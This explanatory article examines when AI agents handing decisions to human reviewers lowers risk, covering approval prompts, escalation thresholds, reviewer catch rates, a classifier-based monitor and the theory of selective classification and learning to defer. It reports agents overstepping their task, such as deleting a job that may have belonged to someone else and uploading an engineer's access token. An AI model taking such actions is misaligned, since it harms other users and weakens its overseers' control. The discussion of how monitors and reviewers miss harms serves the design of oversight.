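# When handing off to a human reduces risk from AI agents

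## What a handoff is and how to tell whether it lowers risk

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling outside programs or sending messages to other agents. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and update records. An agent's mistakes can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's usually do harm through a person who acts on them.

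A handoff passes a decision or a task from an AI agent to a person, the reviewer, who is meant to stop the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, describes one such mistake. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. The company's incident log also includes an agent that deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction, and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster.

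### Forms of handoff

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. For the job, the screen would show the delete command and wait for an answer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found that coding agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Some systems let the person do more than say yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon product with a "return of control" setting that lets the person change the details of an action or add context before it goes ahead.

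A question asked mid-task leaves more for the person to decide. The agent might ask which of several running jobs the user meant. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and agents share, gives the example of a support agent asking about a customer who has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The question comes with fixed options and a default that applies if nobody answers in time. If that default is "go ahead", the reviewer's absence has the same effect as consent.

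A ticket ends the agent's part in the case. Under the same protocol, an agent with low confidence and conflicting evidence declares that it is abstaining and gives a type of reason, such as insufficient evidence. The software then opens a case for a person or a group.

In a full takeover, the person does the work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role they leave to the user. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is the operator and the agent only assists. A collaborator can take control of the agent's work at any time, while a consultant can comment and redirect but may have no means of taking over. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs consent for an action. An observer has only an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat the choice among these roles as a design decision,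 separate from how capable the agent is. Designers do not always leave room for a handoff. Staufer and colleagues found that users could not easily steer five of the 30 agents once a task had begun.

Users start some handoffs by interrupting the agent. An escalation is a handoff started by the agent or a program watching it. The trigger is the signal or rule that determines which cases go to a person. It may be a fixed list of actions, a count, or the agent's estimate of the chance that it is right. If the trigger is an estimate, the agent hands off when the estimate falls below a set level, called the threshold. Claude Code's auto mode uses a count. A classifier (a second model that allows or blocks each action) replaces most approval prompts, and the user gets the decision back after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Under-escalation means handing off less often than the harm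 from errors and the effort of review justify, and over-escalation means handing off more often than they justify.

Most handoffs have little to do with danger. Anthropic had a model classify why Claude Code stopped work. Claude Code was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35% of the stops, asking for missing credentials or access in 12%, and seeking approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%. The number of handoffs in a system is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they prevent.

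### The conditions for preventing a harm

A handoff prevents a harm only if the trigger fires on the harmful case and the handoff comes before the harm. The reviewer must also have the information, time, skill and authority to act, and must decide better than the agent would have.

A trigger that fires on every deletion would have caught the attempt to cancel the wrong job. One that relies on the agent's confidence might have missed it, since a close match between names could make the agent highly confident. How well a confidence-based trigger works depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the agent is right, and discrimination, which is how well the confidence signal separates the cases the agent gets wrong from those it gets right. It is also somewhat unclear which actions should trigger a handoff. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had reviewers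 label 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted towards difficult ones, as risky or not. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

Timing is easy to overlook because approval prompts stop the action by design, but it matters for other handoffs, which don't. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring the time until a person acknowledges a handoff separately from the time until that person has competent control, and counting what the agent does in between. Someone who accepts a takeover within a minute may need another twenty minutes to understand the situation. How much harm the delay causes depends on whether anyone can reverse the action. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible, so a person who takes over late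 can often still repair the damage, though they can't undo the leak of an access token.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk and derive four requirements for the human reviewer. The reviewer must have causal power over the system or its effects, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it. The reviewer must also have self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention, and must want to do the job properly. A stop button that does not work, or a refusal that the organisation routinely ignores, gives the reviewer only a "pseudo-option".

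Agents make it hard to give reviewers epistemic access. If a prompt shows a job's identifier but not its owner, the reviewer has to guess whose job it is. The same difficulty arises when each step looks harmless alone but the sequence is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested approval screens for such sequences and reports that most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from simply giving reviewers the relevant evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that cues must be accessible, observable and timely, and that the reviewer must be able to notice them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that current products meet these demands. They argue that existing interfaces do not support the load on an approver, who has to judge each step as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan, current state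 and earlier actions. That load makes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, more likely. Rubber-stamping is approval without any judgment that could have led to refusal.

The last condition, that the reviewer should decide better than the agent, may not hold, though people often take it for granted. Feng and colleagues point out that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. Developers often build a system because they expect it to outperform the people who then have to supervise it. Learning to defer is a technique that allows for human error by training a system to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a person's.

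### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. The trigger fires on 80% of the harmful actions and 5% of the rest, which sends 16 harmful and 499 harmless actions to the reviewer, 515 in all. The system decides the other 9,485, so its coverage (the share of cases it decides itself) is about 95%. Four of those are harmful, so its selective risk (the error rate on those cases) is about 0.04%.

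The outcome then depends on the catch rate, which is the share of harmful or wrong actions a reviewer stops out of those that reach them. Suppose one reviewer has a catch rate of 80% and another has a catch rate of 14%, close to what Anthropic measured in an experiment with paid testers. Suppose both also wrongly stop 2% of the harmless actions they see.

| Reviewer | Harms prevented | Harms that still occur | Good actions lost | Share of cases approved |
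|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 16 | 4 | 0 | 97% |
| 80% catch rate | about 13 | about 7 | about 10 | 96% |
| 14% catch rate | about 2 | about 18 | about 10 | 98% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Even a perfect reviewer would miss four harms, because the trigger never handed them off. If a quarter of the handoffs also arrived after the damage, the 80% reviewer would prevent fewer than 10 harms instead of 13.

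One of the two middling reviewers prevents six times as much harm as the other, but their approval rates, shown in the last column, differ by only two percentage points. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and treats this as a sign that many click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it, because a perfect reviewer in this example would also approve 97%.

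A handoff also causes losses, because it blocks some good actions and takes up reviewers' effort. If losing a good action counts as 1 unit of loss and each review as a tenth of a unit, either reviewer adds about 61 units. With the 80% reviewer, the handoff prevents more loss than it causes once the average harm exceeds about 5 units. With the 14% reviewer, the average harm has to exceed 27 units. A high catch rate is not enough by itself, since a reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* likewise argues that an approval screen has not succeeded if it lowers unsafe approvals by prompting people to reject everything.

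The example makes an important simplification by treating the catch rate as fixed. A reviewer with 515 cases may do worse on each one than a reviewer with 50.

### When a handoff only moves responsibility

A handoff merely shifts responsibility when it changes who answers for a harm but not how likely or severe that harm is. One can check this by comparing how often harm occurs, and how severe it is, in similar cases with and without the handoff.

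Real harms are rare, so a direct comparison may take a long time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that the system block these test actions before they take effect. The key measure is how much more often the reviewer refuses planted harmful actions than ordinary ones. A reviewer who refuses 2% of each would prevent about a third of one harm in the 10,000 actions above, the same as refusing at random. When approvals are a formality like this, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states.

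Many handoffs will fall between these extremes. The reviewer with the 14% catch rate prevents two harms and becomes answerable for the fourteen that slipped past, but may not deserve the blame for them. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and that a reviewer who meets those conditions and has fitting intentions is effective. Someone who could not have known whose job the agent was deleting lacks epistemic access, even if their name is in the log. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that failures of human-in-the-loop arrangements are often outside the person's control, and warns against human "scapegoating".

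A handoff can still be useful for purposes other than preventing errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists accountability, friction and "warm body" roles for people in automated systems, as well as correcting mistakes. A company may have good reasons to want a named person behind a decision, but it should not count that person as a reduction in risk without evidence that harm has fallen.

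### The right comparison

The comparison so far has been with an agent that nobody checks, which makes handoffs look better than they would against other safeguards. A developer can also forbid the action outright, confine the agent to a sandbox (an isolated environment where its mistakes cannot reach anything of value), screen each action with an automated check, or provide an undo function that makes mistakes easy to reverse. All of these have drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because every new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Anthropic's auto mode relies on a form of undo for edits inside a project folder, which skip the classifier check because version control records the changes.

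The handoff in the worked example looks less valuable when compared with Anthropic's classifier than with doing nothing. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At those rates, it would stop about 17 of the example's 20 harmful actions and block about 40 good ones, with no human review. The reviewer with the 80% catch rate prevented 13 harms and lost 10 good actions, but had to read 515 requests. Fifty-two cases are too few to settle the comparison, and blocking a good action often means only that the agent has to try another route.

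Combining the two does not automatically lower risk. Suppose the classifier sends the actions it would have blocked to the 80% reviewer for approval. The reviewer approves about 39 of the 40 good actions, but also about 3 harmful ones. Adding the reviewer lets more useful work through at a higher risk, which may be a sensible trade.

Anthropic says that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against." It considers the classifier a large improvement for someone who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

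Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this problem. Theory can identify when a handoff is worthwhile. For example, *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the escalation threshold that minimizes the combined losses from errors and review, assuming that the person's answer is correct. Experiments can isolate one condition, as when researchers plant a dangerous command among routine ones and count the refusals, but the count doesn't measure how often real agents propose such commands. Data from deployed systems cover the whole sequence from trigger to outcome. But users choose their own settings, so sessions with and without handoffs differ in who ran them and what was at stake, which makes it hard to tell how much of any difference in harm is due to the handoff. Court cases and statutes show who is held responsible when harm occurs, which the other evidence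 mostly leaves out.

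## Theory: handing off when the human is assumed to be right

Selective classification is the study of systems that may decline to answer. An ordinary classifier has to put every case in some category, but a selective classifier can return "don't know", and the case then goes to someone else. An agent faces much the same choice when it has to either run an action or ask a person. The theory simplifies the problem with the strong assumption that asking the person carries a fixed penalty and the person is always right.

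### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow posed the problem in 1957 for machines that recognise characters, and described the best possible rule for rejecting cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The system estimates the probability of each possible answer, takes the most probable one, and rejects the case if that probability is below a threshold. Hellman and Raviv (1970) note in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that the right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

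No other rule does better with the same number of handoffs. Suppose the system may hand off 100 cases out of 1,000. Each handoff removes that case's chance of error from the system's total expected errors, so the system should hand off the 100 cases with the largest chances of error. Swapping any of them for a safer case would leave more expected errors. The system needs those chances to apply the rule, and Chow's proof assumes that it has their exact values.

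### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk both have exact definitions, which El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) set out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Let g(x) equal 1 if the system decides case x itself and 0 if it hands the case off. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let E stand for the average over all cases. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]

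selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Suppose a system with perfectly calibrated confidence faces 1,000 decisions. It has a 99% chance of being right on 500 of them, 95% on 200, 85% on 100, 70% on 100 and 50% on the last 100. If it makes them all without handing any off, it will make 110 errors on average.

| Hand off when the chance of being right is below | Coverage | Expected errors on cases kept | Selective risk |
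|---|---|---|---|
| (no handoffs) | 100% | 110 | 11.0% |
| 60% | 90% | 60 | 6.7% |
| 75% | 80% | 30 | 3.8% |
| 90% | 70% | 15 | 2.1% |
| 97% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the system's risk-coverage curve. The first 100 handoffs remove 50 errors, while the 200 handoffs between the last two rows remove only 10. If the system picked cases at random, selective risk would stay at 11% however many it handed off, so the drop in the curve reflects how well the confidence signal separates correct answers from errors.

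Chow also showed that one can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking any answers. If the system's confidence is calibrated, adding up its stated chance of being wrong on each case it keeps gives the expected number of errors. A system with bad confidence estimates will therefore produce a bad estimate of its own error rate.

### Deriving the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju state and prove the version of Chow's rule that fits an agent. Let a review cost c_l (for labour) and an error cost c_w (for wrong), with c_w larger than c_l. A correct action costs nothing. If the agent has a chance p of being right, then:

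1. Handing off costs c_l, whatever the agent would have done.
2. Acting costs c_w with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w.
3. Handing off is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w.
4. Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The best threshold is therefore 1 − c_l/c_w. If the loss from an error is four times the loss from a review, the threshold is 75%. When the agent has exactly a 75% chance of being right, acting carries a one-in-four chance of a loss four times as large as a review's, so acting and handing off have the same expected loss.

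The table is consistent with this. When a review costs 1 and an error costs 4, the total costs of the five rows are 440, 340, 320, 360 and 520, and the 75% row has the lowest, at 320. If an error costs 10, the formula gives a threshold of 90%, and the 90% row has the lowest total cost, at 450.

The formula gives each kind of action its own threshold, since some errors do more harm than others. If a bad edit to a file does twice as much harm as stopping for a review, the agent should ask when it is less than 50% sure. If wrongly deleting a colleague's computing job does 200 times as much harm as stopping for a review, the agent should ask when it is less than 99.5% sure. An agent with one threshold for both will either ask about edits too often or delete jobs too readily.

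An inequality in Hellman and Raviv limits the share of cases a system can hand off at a given confidence threshold. If a calibrated system hands off cases where its confidence is below 75%, it has more than a 25% chance of being wrong on each of them. A calibrated system that errs on 11% of all cases can therefore hand off at most 44% of them (11 divided by 25). The system in the table hands off 20%. A system with the same error rate that handed off 60% at this threshold would have to be underconfident.

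### When nobody can state the costs

It can be hard to quantify how bad an error is. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that disengages, where the right numbers are far from obvious. A designer might prefer to set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or to set a minimum coverage, perhaps because reviewers are limited, and minimize selective risk.

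Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) that these approaches and Chow's lead to the same kind of rule. The system ranks cases by expected loss, keeps those below a cut-off and hands off those above it. It may have to decide at random which cases exactly at the cut-off to keep. To reach 85% coverage in the example above, the system would keep a random half of the cases on which it is 70% likely to be right.

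A designer who chooses a target risk is therefore still making a judgement about costs, because any cut-off implies a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a review, even if nobody has written it down. The cut-off that gives a selective risk of 3.8% in the table makes sense if an error costs between about 3.3 and 6.7 times as much as a review. If an error costs less than that, the cut-off hands off too many cases, and if it costs more, too few.

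The result of Franc and colleagues also shows that a confidence score only has to put cases in the right order to reach a target risk or coverage, because the designer can find the cut-off from data. If the designer instead applies the formula 1 − c_l/c_w directly, the score's numerical values must also be correct.

### What biased confidence costs

Suppose an agent's chance of being right is p, but it overstates this by a constant μ and reports p + μ. It hands off when p + μ is below its threshold, which lowers the effective threshold for p by μ. For example, an agent that is 10 points overconfident and has a 75% threshold hands off only when p is below 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

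In the example, the agent now reports 80% on the cases where its real chance is 70%, so it keeps them, and the total cost rises from 320 to 340. An agent that is 15 points underconfident reports 70% where its real chance is 85%. It hands off 100 cases it should have kept, which brings the total cost to 360.

Small biases add little expected loss, at least when stakes are moderate. When the agent keeps a case that it should have handed off, the extra expected loss is c_w multiplied by the distance between p and the correct threshold. A larger bias misroutes more cases, including some further from the threshold, so doubling the bias roughly quadruples the total loss if cases are spread evenly around the threshold. Small biases do more harm when stakes are high. If an error is as bad as 100 reviews, the threshold is 99%, and an agent that is two points overconfident will keep cases on which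 it is 97% likely to be right, each with an expected loss of three reviews.

A constant bias is easy to correct once someone has measured it. The cases are still in the right order, so the designer only has to move the threshold by μ. Real biases are often less regular. In their own experiments, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found models whose bias changed direction from one task to another.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, describe a system that is overconfident about cases it puts in one class and underconfident about cases it puts in the other. With a single threshold, the system accepts too many cases in the first class and rejects too many in the second, and no threshold value fixes both. They propose a separate threshold for each class. They tested this on telling apart crops such as sugar beet and potatoes in satellite-style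 images of English farmland. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because they tuned both rules on the same test data they used to compare them, which favours the rule with more thresholds to adjust.

### What the guarantees promise

Chow assumed known probabilities, whereas a developer has only a sample of past cases. Two results show what a sample can guarantee.

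El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a system that makes no errors on the cases it keeps. They assume that an exact rule determines the right answers and that this rule belongs to a known set of candidates. The system discards every candidate that conflicts with the labelled examples and answers a new case only if all the remaining candidates agree. The true rule is always among them, so any answer they agree on is correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other error-free strategy can have higher coverage.

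The catch is how often the survivors agree. With a finite number N of candidates and m examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least

1 − (0.69 × N + ln(1/δ)) / m

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With 100 candidates, 1,000 examples and δ at 1%, coverage is at least 92.6%. With 10,000 examples it is at least 99.3%. But most classes of model contain infinitely many candidates, and there the guarantee can collapse. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case with points on two facing arcs and straight lines as the candidate rules. However many examples the system sees, the surviving lines agree on a region that contains new points with probability zero, so it has to hand off everything. Kinder distributions, such as mixtures of bell curves, do allow useful coverage.

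An agent's work seems unlikely to meet these conditions. Nobody can list the rules that might determine what a user meant by "cancel my job", and two users may mean different things by it. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) drop the assumption of an exact rule, but their guarantee is weaker. Under certain conditions, the system can match the best candidate rule on the cases it keeps, but that rule may make errors. Their ideal strategy is also computationally hard, so they approximate it.

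Geifman and El-Yaniv give a more practical method. It starts with a trained classifier and any score that ranks its answers by confidence, and uses a fresh sample of m labelled cases to choose the threshold. For each threshold they try, they count the errors above it and use the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. They search about log2(m) thresholds for the most coverage that keeps this limit below the target. Each limit could be wrong by chance, so they divide the permitted failure probability δ among the thresholds they try.

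The theorem guarantees that, with probability greater than 1 − δ, the true selective risk is no higher than the limit the procedure computes. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image recognition with δ set to 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, they used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and could guarantee an error rate of 1% at 79% coverage. On ImageNet, which has far more categories, a 2% error rate was possible at 59% coverage if the right label only had to be among the system's top five guesses. If the top guess had to be right, coverage at the same error rate fell to 26%.

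The 99.9% means that if a developer drew many samples and repeated the procedure on each, fewer than one in a thousand would produce a false limit. The limit applies to the average over all the cases the system keeps, so it may not hold for a particular kind of case. The procedure also doesn't guarantee any level of coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv add that if the confidence score ranks cases badly, the limit can be far from the target.

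Certifying that a harm is rare takes a lot of data. By the same binomial calculation, with one threshold fixed in advance, a developer needs about 690 kept cases with no errors to certify an error rate of at most 1% at 99.9% confidence. Certifying 0.04%, the selective risk in the previous section's worked example, takes more than 17,000 kept cases with no errors, and someone has to know the right answer to every one.

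### If future cases differ from past ones

The guarantees hold only if the sample and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). This assumption can fail in two different ways.

The mix of cases can change while confidence stays calibrated. Suppose the system in the table, with its 75% threshold, still keeps 800 cases out of 1,000, but now has an 85% chance of being right on 400 of them, 95% on 200 and 99% on only 200. Expected errors rise from 30 to 72, and selective risk rises from 3.8% to 9%. A guarantee that selective risk stays below 5% would be false. But Chow's rule would still send each case to the right place, because it depends only on the system's chance of being right on that case.

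The problem is worse if confidence stops matching accuracy. Suppose users start making a new kind of request, and the system is right only 90% of the time on the 500 cases where its confidence is 99%. It now makes 75 errors on the 800 cases it keeps, so the guarantee no longer holds and the threshold is wrong. The system would still hand off exactly 200 cases, so nobody could detect the change from the handoff rate alone.

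Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend the theory to inputs outside the system's training distribution, where low confidence is not the only reason to reject. Agents pose a more basic problem than unfamiliar inputs. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that the i.i.d. assumption generally fails when an agent interacts with an environment over many steps. Each step depends on what the agent did before, so one early mistake can cause many later ones, and a thousand steps from ten tasks contain much less information than a thousand independent cases.

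### Unequal effects across groups

Handing off can also do harm on one group of cases even when it helps on average. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained standard models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each dataset, a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. They then measured each group's accuracy as they raised the confidence threshold.

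Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. For the group with the lowest accuracy to begin with, the results were much less encouraging:

- On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour and gender was the misleading cue, accuracy for the worst group fell as the system abstained more.
- On three datasets it rose in places and fell in others.
- On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage dropped to half, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

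One of the X-ray examples shows how this happens. The task is to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may have gone untreated. A trigger based on low confidence will not send these patients to a doctor.

Jones and colleagues also asked how much of the gap was due to the way the system chose cases. For comparison, they kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but spread them at random, without regard to group. The real systems did worse than this for the worst group. The researchers also prove that when confidence follows a common type of symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve, accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. This fits CelebA, where the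 worst group's accuracy started below 50%.

None of this contradicts Chow. If confidence were calibrated within every group, raising the threshold could not lower any group's accuracy, though some groups might gain faster than others. But confidence can be calibrated on average and still be far too high for one group. This is the problem of biased confidence again, and a single threshold cannot fix it. Jones and colleagues found that training to minimise the worst-off group's loss largely solved this problem. Accuracy then improved for every group as coverage fell, with small gaps left on two datasets. The method requires group labels during training, which developers often won't have.

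Later work has mostly confirmed the effect and looked for ways around it. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) reports the same pattern when the system predicts a number, in this case patients' annual medical expenses. Abstention can also help with fairness. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a result by Schreuder and Chzhen that, in certain cases, a system that has to decide on every input cannot meet some fairness criteria. It also cites work by Yin and colleagues on algorithms that balance abstentions across groups.

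Handoffs may also fall unevenly across groups. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so a confidence threshold sends their cases to people more often. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* raises a similar objection for small subgroups. It proposes deciding their cases consistently with those of the larger groups they belong to, and abstaining only where the evidence rules out every consistent answer. Whether frequent handoffs are bad for a group depends on what happens next. A loan applicant might do better with a careful human than with a system that has little data on people like them, or might wait longer for a worse decision.

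### The missing reviewer

The theory cannot settle that question, because it represents the reviewer only as a cost, c_l. That cost is the same for the first case of the day and the five-hundredth, though DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that real review costs may be uncertain or depend on context. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a self-driving car that alerts its driver, who is "hopefully not sleeping at that time", to take over. Their guarantee covers only the decisions that the car makes itself, so it would hold even if the driver were asleep.

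The answer the system would have given on a rejected case doesn't count towards selective risk either, so it can be anything, as Franc and colleagues observe. This is harmless if the reviewer starts from scratch. But with an approval prompt, the reviewer sees the agent's proposed action and may be swayed by it.

In the example with the 75% threshold, the system hands off 200 cases, of which it would have got 80 wrong. A reviewer who is always right leaves 30 errors, all made by the system. One who is wrong on 10% of the handoffs adds 20, for 50 in total. One who is wrong on 40% adds 80, so even with 200 reviews the total is 110, the same as if the system had worked alone. Selective risk is 3.8% with each of the three reviewers.

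## Theory: handing off when the human also makes mistakes

Once the reviewer can be wrong, the agent's own chance of being right is not enough to decide whether a handoff is worthwhile. Let p be the agent's chance of being right on a case and h the reviewer's chance of being right on the same case. With c_w again the cost of an error and c_l the cost of a review, handing off now costs c_l + (1 − h) × c_w, because the reviewer may also be wrong. It is cheaper than acting when

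p < h − c_l/c_w

Setting h = 1 gives the threshold for a reviewer who is always right. With a fallible reviewer, the threshold changes from case to case. An agent that is 60% likely to be right should hand the case to a reviewer who is 90% likely to be right, provided a review costs less than 30% as much as an error. It should keep the case if the reviewer is only 55% likely to be right, even if the review is free. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that when reviews are free, no rule leads to fewer errors than handing off whenever the reviewer is more likely to be right than the agent.

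### A hundred cases

Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 cases and a human on 80. On the 20 hardest cases the model is right on only 14, so it makes 6 of its 10 errors there. A designer who wants to hand off 20 cases would pick these. Whether the handoff reduces errors depends on how often the human is right on the same 20.

| | Right on 80 easy cases | Right on 20 hard cases | Right overall | Total errors if the human takes the hard cases |
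|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 70% | 90% | 10 (no handoff) |
| Human, version 1 | 85% | 60% | 80% | 12 |
| Human, version 2 | 77.5% | 90% | 80% | 6 |

On the 20 cases handed off, the model would have made 6 errors. The human makes 8 in version 1 and 2 in version 2. Testing the human on a random sample of cases would give a score of 80% in both versions, and a rule based only on the model's confidence would hand off the same 20 cases in both. In version 1, the designer would do just as well by choosing the 20 cases at random. The model would make 8 errors on the 80 cases it kept and the human would make 4 on the other 20, for the same total of 12.

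To reduce errors, the human has to be more accurate than the model on the hard cases, which here means being right on more than 70% of them. The human doesn't have to be better overall. The one in version 2 is worse overall and still removes four errors. Being better overall isn't enough either. Someone who is right on 79 of the easy cases and 13 of the hard ones beats the model overall, by 92 to 90, but giving that person the hard cases raises total errors from 10 to 11. The errors prevented must also justify the effort of reviewing. In version 2, 20 reviews prevent 4 errors, so the handoff is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth more than five reviews.

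Which version applies depends a good deal on who the reviewer is. A user who typed "cancel my job" knows which job they meant, so they will almost certainly pick the right one. An administrator who sees the same list of similar job names as the agent may do no better than the agent.

### Training a system to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer as a way to build the human's strengths and weaknesses into training. Madras and colleagues replace the fixed penalty for each handoff with the loss from the human's actual decision. Training minimizes the sum, over all past cases, of

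(1 − s) × (loss from the model's answer) + s × (loss from the human's answer)

where s is 1 if the system passes the case on and 0 if it doesn't. Training can change the model's answers and the choice of s, but the human's decisions are fixed data. Madras and colleagues prove that if the human's loss is the same on every case, this objective is equivalent to the older one with a fixed penalty. The older theory therefore describes a reviewer who is equally reliable on everything.

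They give the example of a model that detects melanoma and is inaccurate on a rare type without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on that type, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants and health insurance patients. They had no suitable records of real human decisions, so they trained a second model, with access to extra information, to simulate the human. In one experiment they also reversed 30% of its answers for one subgroup (younger defendants in the first dataset, men in the second), which made it less accurate overall than the main model. The system that learned to defer passed on fewer cases from this subgroup and more from the rest. It was more accurate than the fixed-penalty system at every handoff rate, and its best versions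 beat both the model and the simulated human alone. A threshold on the model's score could not have achieved this, because it treats two cases with the same score alike even if the human is good at one and bad at the other. However, the experiment favoured the method because age or sex exactly identified the cases where the human was made less reliable, and real reviewers' errors probably don't follow a single characteristic so closely.

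### The added "defer" class

An error count is hard to minimize directly, so developers train on a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, produces the same decisions as minimizing the error count. Training on an inconsistent surrogate may produce the wrong decisions even with unlimited data.

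Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent surrogate that needs only a small change to an ordinary classifier. They add one more class, "defer", to the list of possible answers. The network gives every class a share, and the shares add up to 1. For a training case with right answer y and human answer m, the loss is

−log(share of y) − [m = y] × log(share of "defer")

where the bracket is 1 if the human was right and 0 if not. The first term raises the share of the right answer. The second raises the share of "defer", but only on cases that the human got right.

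At the minimum, each answer's share is its probability of being right divided by 1 + h, and the share of "defer" is h divided by 1 + h. The denominators are the same, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when h is greater than p. In a hard case from the example, the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right. In version 2, that answer gets a share of 0.7/1.9, or 37%, and "defer" gets 0.9/1.9, or 47%, so the system hands the case off. In version 1, the shares are 44% and 38%, so the system keeps the case.

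Consistency mattered in practice in their experiments. When they adapted the earlier loss from Madras and colleagues, which is not consistent in this sense, to the CIFAR-10 pictures, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss fell towards zero during training while the human's stayed constant, so training favoured the classifier over deferring.

A simpler method is to train the model by itself, train a second model to predict when the human will be right, and compare the two. This is also consistent, but it can waste a model's limited capacity. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, one of which the human classifies perfectly. A simple model trained alone fits both groups poorly. If it is trained together with the handoff rule, it can leave the first group to the human and do well on the other. In 200 such simulated problems, joint training was 6.4 percentage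 points more accurate on average. On CIFAR-10, with only 2,000 training pictures and a simulated human who knew five of the ten categories, joint training reached 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for separate training. With the full training set, its average advantage was about one percentage point.

For agents built on large language models, the simpler method may be the only practical one, because a company that rents such a model usually can't retrain it to suit its own reviewers. A jointly trained model will also do badly on the cases it has learned to leave to the reviewer if the reviewer is ever absent.

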